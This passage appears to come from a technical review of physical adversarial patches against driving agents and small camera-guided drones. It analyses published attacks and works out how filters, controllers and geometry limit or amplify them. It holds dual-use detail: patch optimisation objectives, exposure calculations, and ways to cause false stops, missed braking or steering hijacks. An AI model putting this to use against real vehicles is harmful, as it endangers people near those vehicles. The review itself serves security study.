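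*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, November 2025) provides the most direct support for the claim that closed-loop control absorbs most of a patch's effect. Wong and colleagues tested patches on agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of entries to an annual driving competition. An agent is everything between the sensors and the car's controls, including the controllers and hand-written rules around the network. They ran the submitted code and network weights unchanged, so the protections they tested were ones other teams had built for ordinary driving.

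The three chosen agents use cameras but no laser scanner. TCP and NEAT predict waypoints, which are the next few points for the car to pass through. A PID controller, which reacts to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change, turns the waypoints into steering and throttle. Both agents also follow a route of GPS target points. If the direction of the waypoints differs too much from the direction of the next target, a rule uses the target's direction instead. Rails uses no waypoints or GPS targets, and its network outputs driving commands directly.

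The attacker in this test has white-box access to the network but does not know the controller or the rules, cannot alter the GPS signal, and cannot change the patch after placing it. Wong and colleagues drove each agent through the chosen locations several times and computed patches on the recorded images. They had two attack goals. To stop a waypoint agent, they minimised

$$\sum_i \left(x_i^2 + y_i^2\right)$$

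where $(x_i, y_i)$ is the position of waypoint $i$ relative to the car. This pulls the waypoints towards the car, so that the controller has nowhere to drive to. For Rails they maximised the braking command instead. To steer an agent, they minimised the squared differences between its predicted speed and direction and the ones they wanted.

All tests took place in one simulated town. On a straight section, Road #5, the goals were to stop the car or to send it left into the opposing lane. On a right-hand bend, Turn #2, the goal was to make it drive straight on. With no patches, all three agents completed both routes without an infraction.

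| Agent | Network output | Stopping patch | Steering patches | Steering patches, rules disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | waypoints and commands | car stopped | prediction shifted, steering near normal | car left its lane |
| NEAT | waypoints | car stopped | prediction shifted, steering near normal | steering still near normal |
| Rails | commands | car stopped | no result reported | no result reported |

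The stopping attack worked on every agent. For TCP, Wong and colleagues compared four conditions: no patch, a patch of random noise, a patch computed without allowing for colour and lighting differences, and one that allowed for them. Only the last stopped the car, and it did so in all three repetitions. The failure of the noise patch shows that the car stopped because of the pattern, not just because there was an odd object on the road.

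The steering attack failed at first on both TCP and NEAT, although the patches changed the aim angle, which is the direction the agent calculates from the predicted waypoints. On Road #5, TCP's aim angle turned left, as the attackers wanted, but the steering command did not. On Turn #2, both agents predicted a weaker right turn but still steered round the bend.

For TCP, the GPS rule explains this. When Wong and colleagues disabled the agent's rules, the same patches drove the car out of its lane. With the rules active, they also replaced the prediction with a constant left turn, a larger error than a patch is likely to cause, and the car still stayed in its lane. They calculated from the competition's routes that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the town.

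NEAT's result is harder to explain. The patch still failed when NEAT's rules were disabled, and Wong and colleagues suggest that the PID controller was responsible. But with the rules off, the same controller let a constant false aim angle through, and the car left its lane. The patch may have shifted the angle too little or too irregularly to have this effect. That would support the argument about filters only for weak or short errors.

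Wong and colleagues turned off the simulator's lighting effects on the patches because daylight bleached the patches' colours. This made the tests easier for the attacker, so the steering attack's failure is more convincing and the stopping attack's success somewhat less so. But they computed the patches against the network alone. An attacker who knew the GPS rule could look for shifts small enough not to trigger it, and two locations are too few to show that this would fail.

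The stopping result also shows a gap in the attenuation claim. The GPS rule checks the car's direction, so it doesn't catch a car that stops on its route. A car that brakes in front of a patch also keeps the patch in view, so its exposure is no longer limited, and the feedback that corrects a wrong turn can sustain the false stop.

Three months later, *Beyond Crash* reported the opposite result for steering. Its reactive patches appeared on a screen at the back of a car about 12 metres ahead of the victim. TCP ended at the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 simulated routes. Some of the patches were for turns of only 6°, and the paper describes small errors accumulating as the victim repeatedly replans. In principle, a rule that reacts only to large deviations might miss such errors. But the two studies used different versions of TCP and CARLA, so it is unclear whether the GPS rule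 that stopped the earlier attack was active in the later study.

The attack's success rate in *Beyond Crash* fell with distance. TCP reached the attacker's destination on all 13 routes with one intersection, 11 of 13 with two and 10 of 13 with three. The paper attributes the decline to the victim's repeated attempts to return to its planned route, but it attributes most individual failures to simulator crashes, narrow roads, and traffic or red lights that disrupted the attacker's position. The decline is therefore weak evidence that the victim's own corrections defeated the attack.

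### What carries over to a palm-sized drone

On a palm-sized drone the override argument mostly fails. The other four survive, each under conditions that only flight tests can check.

TCP's rule worked because the agent had a second source of information about where to go. DroNet and PULP-DroNet have no planned route, and their steering output passes through little more than a filter. Of the three driving agents, Rails most resembles a nano-drone, because its network outputs commands directly and it has no GPS rule. However, Wong and colleagues report no steering attack on Rails.

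Earlier research on cars partly fills this gap. *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) attacked end-to-end driving networks in simulation by painting black lines on the road. The attacks were highly effective on right turns and less so on straight roads, possibly because a car on a bend has to steer correctly at the right moment, whereas on a straight road it has more time to recover. If the same holds for drones, a patch near a bend is a greater threat than one halfway down a corridor. PULP-DroNet already had little margin for error on sharp bends, since it needed extra tape on the floor to get round them.

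The override argument still applies to larger drones. One that flies outdoors between GPS waypoints could use the same kind of rule as TCP, and TrailNet's separate obstacle avoidance could have stopped some wrong movements. But such rules can also override a correct camera-based decision. Wong and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPS-based rules caused errors in ordinary driving.

How long a drone is exposed to a patch depends on the patch's size as well as the drone's speed. If a pattern has to fill a certain share of the image to work, the distance over which it works grows with its width, so exposure time is roughly proportional to width divided by speed. A 30-centimetre poster seen from a drone at 0.5 metres per second gives about the same exposure as a 3-metre patch seen from a car at 5 metres per second. At 1.5 metres per second, the drone has only a third of that time. A small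 patch can therefore offset the extra exposure that slow flight gives the attacker. But a drone that hovers in front of a person, as one with PULP-Frontnet does, may face a patch for as long as someone holds it up. The exposure argument therefore holds mainly for fixed patches that the drone flies past, and testing it requires flights at several speeds with the same pattern.

The argument about the changing view is probably stronger for a drone. If a camera produces an image 160 pixels wide, as in PULP-Frontnet, and has an assumed horizontal field of view of 60°, a 30-centimetre poster is about 42 pixels wide at 1 metre, 21 at 2 metres and 10 at 4 metres. If the drone pitches by 15° to accelerate, a poster at the centre of the image moves more than three-quarters of the way to the upper or lower edge. A successful attack can itself cause this movement, because the drone has to tilt to follow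 the false command.

Low resolution alone may not protect the drone, however. The patches that stopped the cars in the CARLA Leaderboard tests were coarse patterns of a few hundred pixels at most. Wong and colleagues found that finer patches work on agents with sharper cameras, which suggests that an attacker can match the pattern to the camera. They also found that steering needed larger patches than stopping, with two listed at 6 m² each compared with one at 4 m². A drone with a low-resolution camera could therefore be open to false stops at distances where a patch can't steer it.

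Blur and lighting can also weaken the attack. *Beyond Crash* tested one route under 14 combinations of weather and lighting, and in three of them the attack failed to hold the victim to the full route. Heavy rain hid the details of the patch in two cases, and reflected low sun changed its colours in the third. Indoor drones are not exposed to rain, but their small cameras have problems with movement and glare. Researchers can measure the combined effect only by recording the network's output throughout a real approach, including the images in which the patch is tilted, blurred or half out of the frame.

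Filters smooth isolated errors on drones as they do on cars, but the drone's inertia adds little further smoothing. A quadrotor tilted by 15° accelerates at about 2.6 metres per second squared, so it can reach a sideways speed of 1 metre per second in 0.4 seconds. At PULP-DroNet's slowest frame rate, that is two or three images. Flight tests have to show whether the patch works without interruption for long enough that the filters don't smooth out its effect.

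The argument that a drone will steer back needs the most care, because a small drone may have no route to return to. A car that follows GPS targets still has its original route after a wrong turn, but DroNet has no destination and follows whatever lane or corridor it sees. In a single corridor, it would probably return to the middle after a brief push. At a junction, the same push could send it into a side corridor, where it would fly normally but move further from its original path. PULP-Frontnet has a similar weakness, because if a false position estimate turns the drone far enough, the real person drops out of view and the drone cannot use the next images to correct the error. A fair test would follow the drone for several seconds after the patch has left its view, both in a plain corridor and at a junction, and compare its path with flights past a random pattern of the same size.

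## How a wrong network output becomes a wrong flight path

DroNet's outputs change easily when an attacker can edit its camera images directly. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Deep-Learning-Based Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2022) computed faint perturbations that a white-box attacker could insert into the video as it is sent over Wi-Fi. They measured the effects on single frames from DroNet's public image sets, without testing a patch or flying a drone, and also tried two ways of hardening the network.

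Their optimisation attack looks for the smallest change to an image $x$ that moves the network's output by at least a chosen amount $\tau$:

$$\min_{x'}\; \lVert x' - x \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert F(x') - F(x) \rVert \ge \tau$$

Here $x'$ is the altered image, and $F$ gives the steering value and the collision probability. Marcello (2025) reproduces the results in lecture slides that share the paper's title. The last column compares the size of the perturbation with the size of the image, both measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values.

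| Required change in output ($\tau$) | Images on which the attack succeeded | Average perturbation relative to the image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 5.6% |
| 0.25 | 99.9% | 10.9% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 16.3% |
| 0.75 | 93.7% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 89.2% | 24.9% |

Before filtering, a change of 0.1 in the steering value alone corresponds to 9° of heading, and a change of 1.0 corresponds to 90°. Tian and colleagues call the altered images imperceptible, which is more plausible for the top row than for the bottom row, where the perturbation is a quarter of the size of the image.

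They also call this attack targeted, while Hanfeld and colleagues class it as untargeted. The formula supports the untargeted label, because $\tau$ sets how far the output must move but not in which direction. For an image of a clear, straight corridor, the correct steering value and collision probability are both 0. With $\tau = 1$, commands to stop, turn 90° left or turn 90° right would all count as successes. Marcello's slides give steering the drone in a specific wrong direction as an example of the attack's goal, but the constraint doesn't require this. The 89% therefore measures how easily DroNet's output moves, and is only weak evidence of how well an attacker can choose that output.

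Part of the disagreement comes from differences in what the networks output. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019) describes attacks on two kinds of car-steering network. One chooses between left, straight and right, so an attacker can choose which wrong answer to aim for. The other predicts a steering angle, and the attack pushes that prediction further from the true value. Tian and colleagues require the error in the angle to reach a minimum size, which makes the attack harder but still doesn't aim for a particular wrong angle.

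Despite its name, the non-targeted attack is the more directional of the two. As Marcello describes the algorithm, it calculates how strongly each pixel affects the steering value and the collision probability, and keeps the most influential pixels. It then lightens or darkens each one, whichever raises the sum of the two outputs. To a first approximation, this always pushes the drone towards braking, a turn to one particular side, or both.

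Neither method could keep up with a live flight. DroNet processes a new image every 0.05 seconds, while on a workstation with four graphics cards the faster method takes about 0.1 seconds per image and the optimisation attack takes 7.42 seconds. An attacker can avoid this problem by computing a patch beforehand, but the patch then has to work on images the attacker has never seen. Nemcovsky and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, point out that most earlier attacks on networks with continuous outputs altered single images directly, whereas a patch in a scene acts on a process that evolves over time. Estimating the effect of a wrong output in flight requires following it through the control rule image by image.

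### What the filters let through

Suppose that the network's output is wrong by the same amount on $n$ images in a row. In a filter of DroNet's type with constant $g$, each new image closes a share $g$ of the gap between the old command and the wrong one. After $n$ images, the share of the error that has reached the command is

$$1 - (1-g)^n$$

| Wrong images in a row | Steering, both versions ($g = 0.5$) | Speed, original DroNet ($g = 0.7$) | Speed, PULP-DroNet ($g = 0.3$) |
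|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 75% | 91% | 51% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 97% | 66% |
| 6 | 98% | 99.9% | 88% |
| 9 | 99.8% | over 99.9% | 96% |

The constants apply per image, so a faster processor gives the drone less protection against an error that lasts a given time. Three images take half a second at 6 images per second and a sixth of a second at 18.

Even for a single bad image, the 50% in the first row overstates how much PULP-DroNet's steering filter helps. The error stays in the command over the following images, shrinking to 25%, 12.5% and so on. In the version by Palossi and colleagues, the command is a rate of turn, so the heading error is the running total of these amounts, and 50% + 25% + 12.5% + … adds up to 100%. If the next outputs are neutral, the drone turns more smoothly and slightly later, but by exactly as much as it would have without a filter. The final heading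 error shrinks only if later images steer the drone back.

Filters do help against errors that change sign. With a filter constant of 0.5, a steering error that switches sides on every image shrinks to a third of its size in the command, and what remains largely cancels out in the heading. If nine images each produced a turn of the same size, randomly left or right, the net turn would typically be about as large as three turns in the same direction. The dispute over the word "targeted" therefore matters for flight. An attack designed only to cause a large error may push left on one image and right on the next, so the control rule averages much of its effect away, while a patch that always pushes the same way keeps almost all of its effect.

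*Beyond Crash* reports this kind of persistent deflection in physical tests on a ground vehicle. The vehicle was set to drive straight while the attack system showed a fixed sequence of patches. The left patch turned the steering an average of 20.5° to the left, and the right patch turned it an average of 13.1° to the right in one setting and 10.0° in another. The straight patch brought it back close to zero. But the steering peaked at 50° under the left patch, so treating the error as constant is a simplification even when its direction stays the same.

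### How long the patch is large enough

How many wrong images an attacker gets depends on geometry. At distance $d$, a camera with a horizontal field of view $\varphi$ sees a strip $2d\tan(\varphi/2)$ wide. A patch of width $W$ that faces the camera therefore fills a share $f$ of the image width at the distance

$$d = \frac{W}{2f\tan(\varphi/2)}$$

For example, suppose a patch 0.6 metres wide can fool the network once it fills 20% of the image width. For a lens with an 87° field of view, the formula gives a distance of 1.58 metres at which this happens. A drone flying straight at the patch at 1 metre per second covers that distance in about 1.6 seconds and, at 6 images per second, processes about nine images. The lens angle and the 20% are assumptions, not measured properties of PULP-DroNet.

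The 20% figure may well be too favorable to the attacker. The patch that Yin and colleagues computed for a corridor robot covered half the width of the network's input, in the middle of the image. The table shows what happens if a patch has to be that large, with image counts rounded down.

| Speed | Patch works from 20% of image width | Patch works from 50% of image width |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 3.2 s, 18 images | 1.3 s, 7 images |
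| 1 m/s | 1.6 s, 9 images | 0.6 s, 3 images |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.1 s, 6 images | 0.4 s, 2 images |

These are all upper limits, because they count the time until the drone touches the patch. In the last 32 centimetres, the patch is wider than the image. A patch beside the flight path leaves the view earlier. If its centre is 0.7 metres to the side, its outer edge leaves the image when the drone is still about a metre away, and the drone sees the whole patch at a useful size in only about four images.

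### From a false turn to a displaced path

Extending the illustration to heading error and path deviation, both relative to the corridor's centre line, requires more assumptions. PULP-DroNet flies along the middle of a straight corridor at a constant 1 metre per second, so the correct steering value is zero. The patch produces a false turn rate of 30° per second, a round figure chosen for convenience, on all nine images. It does not change the collision output, and the drone carries out each turn command at once. For now, the patch also keeps working however far the drone turns.

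Each image eventually adds 5° of turn, because a turn rate of 30° per second lasts for a sixth of a second. After nine images, the drone points 40° away from the corridor's direction and is 46 centimetres to one side of the centre line. It turns another 5° as the filter runs down, for a total of 45°. Without the filter, the drone would turn the same 45° in total, but after nine images it would be 56 centimetres off the line, about 10 centimetres further.

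For small angles, with the filter left out, the general relations are

$$\Delta\psi = \omega T, \qquad y \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,v\,\omega\,T^2$$

where $\Delta\psi$ is the heading error, $\omega$ the false turn rate in radians per second, $T$ the exposure time, $v$ the speed and $y$ the sideways displacement. If the patch works over a distance $D$, then $T = D/v$ and the displacement is about $\omega D^2/2v$. Doubling the width of the patch doubles $D$ and quadruples the displacement, while doubling the drone's speed only halves it. A larger poster thus gains the attacker more than a faster drone takes away.

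At 45° to the corridor, the drone drifts sideways at 0.7 metres per second. In a corridor 2 metres wide, the drone reaches the wall about 0.8 seconds after the ninth image, unless the steering output turns it back or the collision output stops it within the next four or five images.

Some policies do not steer back to their old line. Smolyanskiy and colleagues repeated their forced-rotation test with two networks that estimated only the drone's heading relative to the trail. One followed the path the rotations had created, with almost no visible correction, and the other struggled to recover in a reasonable time. TrailNet recovered quickly because it also estimated the sideways offset. DroNet has no separate offset output, so it is unclear how well it would return to the centre line after a patch. Loquercio and colleagues observed that DroNet usually flew in a random direction at intersections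 and in open spaces, so it may have no preferred line at a junction.

### Turning away from the patch and towards it

Each time the drone turns, the patch shifts across the camera image, an effect the nine images do not include. The direction of the shift determines how long the attack lasts.

Keep the same drone, lens, patch and false turn rate, but now let the patch work only while the whole of it is in view. The patch stands parallel to the drone's starting image plane, 1.58 metres ahead. Following the drone's position and heading from image to image gives these results:

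| Position of the patch and effect on the drone | Images on which the patch works | Final heading error |
|---|---|---|
| straight ahead, drone turns to either side | 5 | 25° |
| 0.7 m to one side, drone turns away from it | 2 | 10° |
| 0.7 m to one side, drone turns towards it | 9 | 45° |

When the patch is straight ahead, any turn moves it towards the edge of the image. By the sixth image, part of the patch is outside the frame and the drone is only 13 centimetres off the centre line. The drone's own movement has cut the heading error from 45° to 25°, which the filter could not do. If the patch is off to one side and the drone turns away from it, the attack ends after a third of a second.

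When the drone turns towards the patch, the patch moves back towards the middle of the image and grows, which makes the next turn easier to cause. The whole patch appears in nine images, compared with four if the drone had flown straight on, and the drone ends up almost touching it. A single stationary pattern can in principle draw a drone in from the side, but it can push the drone away only briefly. This seriously limits the takeover claim, because a path the attacker chose will usually include turns away from the patch.

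The umbrella attack in *FlyTrap* exploits a similar feedback loop in the drone's distance from its target. The pattern disturbs the tracking network, the distance controller moves the drone closer, and the umbrella then fills more of the image. Attacking DroNet and its successors this way is harder because a poster is a real surface, so the collision output should rise as the drone approaches it. To bring the drone all the way to the poster, the patch would have to produce a false turn and suppress the collision output on the same images.

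### False braking and missed braking

Braking errors behave differently from steering errors, mainly because PULP-DroNet can bypass its speed filter to brake. In the collision tests by Palossi and colleagues, the target speed dropped to zero as soon as the collision output rose above 0.7, so one image is enough to start the drone braking. If the next output is normal again and the filter starts from zero, the speed command climbs back to 30%, 51% and 66% of the maximum over three images, so a single false alarm causes a jolt rather than the stop that a sustained one would cause.

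A drone that stops because of a patch keeps the patch in view, as the stopped cars did in the CARLA tests, so the false stop may last until the battery runs out. Palossi and colleagues' drone hovered for about 340 seconds in a test with its vision processor running.

To make the drone miss a real obstacle, a patch has to keep the collision output low continuously. In the same collision tests, an obstacle appeared 2 metres in front of a drone flying at 1.5 metres per second, the highest speed at which it still stopped in time. If the drone brakes at 2.6 metres per second squared, the deceleration that a 15° tilt allows, it needs 0.43 metres to stop, so the patch has to prevent braking over the first 1.57 metres. The drone covers that distance in about one second, or six images.

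Suppose the patch works on 80% of images, independently from one to the next. It then has a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of suppressing all six correct alarms, whereas a patch that triggers false alarms equally reliably has a more than 99.9% chance of triggering at least one in six images. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, because they tend to occur at particular distances and angles, but the cut-off still makes the drone quick to stop, so an attacker can halt it more easily than make it crash. To make the drone miss an obstacle, the patch must also push the output well below 0.7, because an output of 0.6 would still reduce the target speed towards 40% of the maximum.

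Moderate false braking can make a wrong turn somewhat worse. If a patch holds the collision output at 0.5, the drone slows towards half its speed without triggering the cut-off, so the false turn lasts longer. But a slower drone also turns more sharply for each metre it flies, which takes the patch out of view before the drone reaches it. In the model used for the turns above, when the patch is straight ahead, halving the speed from the start raises the number of images on which the patch works from five to six and the final heading error from 25° to 30°. When the drone turns towards the patch, the number of images rises from nine to about eleven and the error from 45° to about 55°.

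| Failure | What the patch has to achieve | Effect of the drone's response on exposure |
|---|---|---|
| False braking | one output above 0.7 to start it, repeated ones to stop the drone | longer, because the drone slows or hovers |
| Missed braking | low output on every image until it is too late to stop | none, the drone flies on as before |
| Wrong turn away from the patch | the same wrong direction on a few images in a row | shorter |
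| Wrong turn towards the patch | the same wrong direction, with no correct alarm | longer |

Of these failures, a false stop should be the easiest to cause with a single stationary patch, but it gives the attacker the least control over where the drone goes.

### The same reasoning for a trail-following drone

There appears to be no published attack on a trail-following drone, with either a printed patch or altered images. The survey *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (2025) likewise describes research on attacks against navigation agents as relatively limited. TrailNet's published control rule still allows an estimate of how a wrong network output would change the flight path.

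The rule bases each decision only on the current six probabilities and uses a 20° cap instead of a filter. But the drone measures the 20° from its current heading, so a patch that keeps producing the same output keeps turning the drone. How fast it turns depends on the autopilot and on how far ahead the controller places the waypoint.

At 2 metres per second, the speed of the forced-rotation test, a drone that held a course 20° away from the trail would move sideways at 0.68 metres per second. Starting in the middle of a trail 1.5 metres wide, it would reach the edge in 1.1 seconds. If its camera has a field of view of 60°, the angle to which Smolyanskiy and colleagues cropped some of their training videos, the 0.6-metre patch fills 20% of the image width from 2.6 metres away. The drone would then be exposed to the patch for up to 1.3 seconds, or 26 decisions at the controller's rate of 20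 per second. On these figures, an attack that worked continuously would barely have time to push the drone off the trail. The narrower view also makes the patch more likely to leave the image. A patch straight ahead at 2.6 metres starts to do so after a turn of about 23°, little more than a single full command.

TrailNet's separate probabilities for heading and offset offer some protection, because a patch has to fool both estimates to produce the full 20° turn. If it fools only the heading estimate, so that the network assigns full probability to the drone facing right of the trail, the rule adds 10° to the left. As the drone drifts left, the correct offset estimate subtracts up to 10°, which can stop the turn but not reverse it, so the drone continues on the wrong heading. If the patch fools only the offset estimate, the drone turns left until the correct heading estimate cancels the false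 10°, then flies at a constant angle to the trail. In both cases the correct estimate limits the turn, but the drone still leaves the trail if the patch's effect lasts long enough. If the false heading output were weaker, the offset estimate could turn the drone back.

The drone's network for detecting people and vehicles ran only once a second, so it would process one or two images during the exposure and have few chances to help. But the depth estimation ran 30 times a second and could detect the poster, or the trees beside the trail, regardless of the pattern printed on the poster.

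## Whether a fixed pattern is enough or the attacker must react

A stationary pattern that always has the same effect can draw a drone towards itself, but can push the drone away only briefly. Researchers have looked for ways around this limit, mostly with simulated cars. Some design a fixed patch by taking into account the movement it will cause, while others use a reactive patch.

### From recorded drives to closed-loop driving

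*DeepBillboard* (2020) describes a roadside billboard pattern computed from a series of images recorded as a car drove past. This single pattern had to shift the steering output in all of the images, and the average steering error was 8.8°. But as von Stein, Shriver and Elbaum (2023) point out in *DeepManeuver*, the car in that test did not act on the network's output. It stayed close to the path where the images were recorded, which is the best case for the pattern. A car that followed the false output would leave that path and see the billboard from positions the computation had not covered, and a pattern with a stronger initial effect would take it there sooner.

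*Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, Garimella and colleagues, 2019) extends the earlier attack that used black lines painted on the road. For each candidate pattern, the researchers simulated a whole drive in CARLA, which took 20 to 40 seconds, and scored the result, so every score included the car's reactions. A statistical search method then used the scores so far to choose the next candidate, without needing access to the network's parameters.

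The attack's success on a straight road depended heavily on how Boloor and colleagues scored candidate patterns. They first looked for patterns that steered the car to one side, scoring each by the sum of the car's steering angles over the drive. The car stayed in its lane on 99% of 600 drives. When they instead scored the absolute difference from normal steering, which gave up control over the direction of the swerve, the car entered the opposite lane on 77%. They explain that the car tends to recover after a swerve, so its steering one way and then the other cancels out in the sum.

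Boloor and colleagues also tried to make the car take a turn of their choice at a three-way junction, and counted only drives without a collision or lane violation. The driving network takes a command such as "turn left" along with the image. They gave it the command for the turn they wanted and recorded the steering. They then restored the original command and searched for painted lines that reproduced the recorded steering.

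| Turn the car should take | Turn the attacker wanted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| right | straight on | 25.9% |
| left | straight on | 23.7% |
| straight on | right | 14.8% |
| left | right | 14.3% |
| right | left | 1.4% |
| straight on | left | 0% |

These rates appear to be shares of all the patterns tried in the search. An attacker could paint only a pattern that worked, so even 14% may be enough. But Boloor and colleagues don't report how often a successful pattern works on repeated drives, which the attacker would need to know.

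Junctions suit a fixed pattern because the network has already learned every available turn. The pattern only has to switch the car from one turn to another, which the network then completes as it normally would. When Boloor and colleagues examined which parts of the image influenced the network most, the painted lines seemed to work by resembling a kerb. In one right turn, the lines changed the steering output from 0.58 to the right to 0.18 to the left. DroNet also depends on line-like features, so a similar attack on it is plausible, though the painted lines were never tested on a drone.

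### Computing a pattern along the path it causes

In DeepManeuver, the victim's reactions become part of the computation. Von Stein and colleagues alternate between simulating the drive and adjusting the pattern. At each simulated moment, their program compares the car's position with the manoeuvre the attacker wants and works out which steering angle would bring the car closer to it. It adjusts the billboard, lets the car drive one step with the new pattern in view, and stores the next image and steering angle. In simplified notation, the adjustment at step $n$ is

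$$\min_{P}\; L_1\big(f(x_n, P),\, \psi^{*}_n\big) + \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} L_2\big(f(x_t, P),\, \psi_t\big)$$

Here $f(x_t, P)$ is the network's steering output for image $x_t$ with pattern $P$ on the billboard, $\psi^{*}_n$ is the steering angle the attacker wants now, and $\psi_t$ is the angle the car reached at an earlier step. $L_1$ and $L_2$ measure the differences between the outputs and these angles. The term with $L_1$ moves the newest output towards the wanted angle, while the sum keeps the outputs on earlier images close to the angles the car reached then.

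The sum is necessary because all the images share one pattern. If an adjustment improved the turn at 15 metres from the billboard but spoiled the turn at 25 metres, a car on a fresh drive would never reach the position the adjustment was made for.

The computation usually starts 28 metres from the billboard and ends when the car passes it, crashes or nearly leaves the track. Von Stein and colleagues then freeze the pattern and test it on new drives, which differ slightly because the simulator is noisy. The patch is still fixed, since all the reacting happens beforehand in the simulator.

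DeepManeuver tests its attack on a car steered by DAVE-2, a network design from NVIDIA. The researchers trained the network on 82,193 simulated images, and it processed 15 images a second, each 240 × 135 pixels. They could not run the published code for DeepBillboard, so they compared DeepManeuver with their own reconstruction of it and with an improved version, DBB+. DBB+ adds random noise to the images during the computation, as DeepManeuver does, and uses a second recording of the normal drive. For each condition, the researchers computed 50 patterns meant to make the car leave the road on a chosen side or crash, and tested each pattern on 10 drives. The table gives the success rates for the coarsest billboard, a grid of 5 × 5 squares.

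| Road and direction of the attack | DeepBillboard | DBB+ | DeepManeuver |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight, to the left | 0.6% | 8.8% | 26.4% |
| straight, to the right | 99.3% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| right-hand bend, to the left | 0.2% | 6.4% | 54.6% |
| right-hand bend, to the right | 47.2% | 99.6% | 100% |
| left-hand bend, to the left | 1.4% | 0.6% | 9.2% |
| left-hand bend, to the right | 67.6% | 88.2% | 85.6% |

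Averaged over these conditions and two finer grids, the success rates are 26% for DeepBillboard, 38% for DBB+ and 47% for DeepManeuver. The direction of the attack mattered even more than the method. DeepManeuver succeeded on 76% of drives to the right and 17% to the left. Von Stein and colleagues attribute this gap to the training data, which contained more right turns than left. The billboard's position may also have contributed. It stands to the right of the road in their opening illustration, and if the test billboards did too, a car turning right would have kept the pattern in view for longer.

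Two further comparisons used a left turn on a straight road and a 10 × 10 grid. Starting the computation at 20 metres instead of 28 cut DeepManeuver's success rate from 31% to 5%, so it needs a long approach. It succeeded on 3% of drives without added noise and 45% with the best noise level. DBB+ never exceeded 1% at any noise level tested, so noise helped only when combined with the simulated reactions.

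An average steering error can also be misleading. On the same road, and again aiming for a left turn, DeepManeuver drove the car off the road on 21% to 30% of drives, yet the average error over all its drives pointed slightly to the right. The many failed drives drifted a little to the right and outweighed the large swerves of the successful ones. DeepBillboard's 8.8° is also an average steering error, and it comes from a car that did not move in response.

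A fixed pattern can also make the car do different things at different points on its path. As the car approaches, the billboard looks larger and its angle changes, so the same pattern can produce one output at 25 metres and another at 10. Von Stein and colleagues used this effect for manoeuvres with several target positions. They computed 25 patterns for each manoeuvre, tested each pattern on 10 drives, and counted a drive as successful if the car's centre passed within 1 metre of every target.

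- For driving along the road and then into the billboard, the success rate was close to 100%.
- For cutting a corner, it was 68%, though on three drives the car went straight on instead.
- For changing lanes, it was a little over 50%, rising above 85% with a tolerance of 2 metres.

This is evidence that an attacker can lead a vehicle along a short chosen path without reacting to the vehicle's movements. But a tolerance of 1 metre would cover the full width of a 2-metre corridor, so it suits a road better. The car also started every drive in the middle of the road. A drone approaching a poster can vary in height, tilt, sideways position and heading, so a fixed pattern would have to work from far more starting conditions.

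The drone would also see the pattern in fewer images. At 40 kilometres per hour, a speed for which von Stein and colleagues give the car's turning rate, the car covers 28 metres in 2.5 seconds, or about 37 images. PULP-DroNet received about nine images in the earlier example of a drone flying at a 60-centimetre poster at 1 metre per second. Von Stein and colleagues say their method could be used on drones, among other vehicles, but they tested it only on this car, and they expect weaker results against better networks. Their program pasted the pattern into the simulated images, so the tests did not include the effects of printing or lighting.

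### Changing the pattern as the victim moves

The idea of a reactive patch goes back at least to 2019, when *Adaptive Adversarial Videos on Roadside Billboards*, by Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, proposed a video billboard. A camera on the billboard measures the position and heading of the approaching car, and the billboard shows an image computed for that view. The attacker has white-box access to the driving network and chooses the steering angle for each position along the desired path. Like DeepManeuver, the method simulates the car's reactions when computing the attack, but it produces a series of images instead of a single image that compromises between views.

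Patel and colleagues demonstrated the attack in CARLA on the same type of driving network that Boloor and colleagues used. They needed the changing images to make a car on a straight road turn abruptly left, because a single image failed. A single image was enough to make a car drive straight on instead of turning right. Similarly, the painted lines at the junction never made a car turn left from a straight course, but had their highest success rate in keeping it from turning right. Together, these results suggest that whether an attacker must react depends partly on the manoeuvre. However, Patel and colleagues show only sample drives and give no success rates.

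*JackZebra*, the system described in *Beyond Crash* (February 2026), adds a rule that corrects the victim's path. Besides its screen, the attacking car has a rear-facing camera, and it stores patches for five steering directions: 18° or 6° to either side, and straight on. The camera estimates where the victim is relative to the attacker's chosen route. The rule then calculates the steering correction

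$$\Delta\phi = -k_l\, l_v - k_\theta\, \Delta\theta$$

where $l_v$ is the victim's sideways distance from the chosen route, $\Delta\theta$ is the difference between its heading and the route's direction, and $k_l$ and $k_\theta$ are constants. The screen shows the patch closest to this correction. To avoid constant switching, the patch changes only when the wanted correction has changed by more than about 4°. The attacker needs neither the victim's planned route nor the outputs of its network during the drive.

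A hijack counts as successful if the victim comes within a set distance of the attacker's destination, for example 6 metres, before time runs out. By this measure, JackZebra succeeded on 34 of 39 simulated routes against TCP and the same number against a second driving system. *Beyond Crash* also reports that the victim's steering changed in the intended direction after 73% of patch switches with one system and about 78% with the other. Most routes succeeded even though roughly a quarter of the switches failed, because a victim that did not respond drifted from the route, which triggered another correction under the attacker's rule.

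Some of this success may come from the attacking car itself, since a driving network may tend to follow a vehicle in front of it even without a patch. *Beyond Crash* gives no success rate for the same routes with a blank screen, so the 34 successes reflect the combined effect of the car and its patches.

The physical test left out the corrections. In two indoor settings, a small model car with a phone on its back showed a preset sequence of patches to another model car. The patches deflected the steering towards the intended side by an average of 10.0° to 20.5°, out of a possible 60°. With the straight patch, the steering still averaged 5.3° to the left in one setting. Different patches turned the steering in opposite directions, which is good evidence that the pattern matters, since a bright screen alone could hardly do that.

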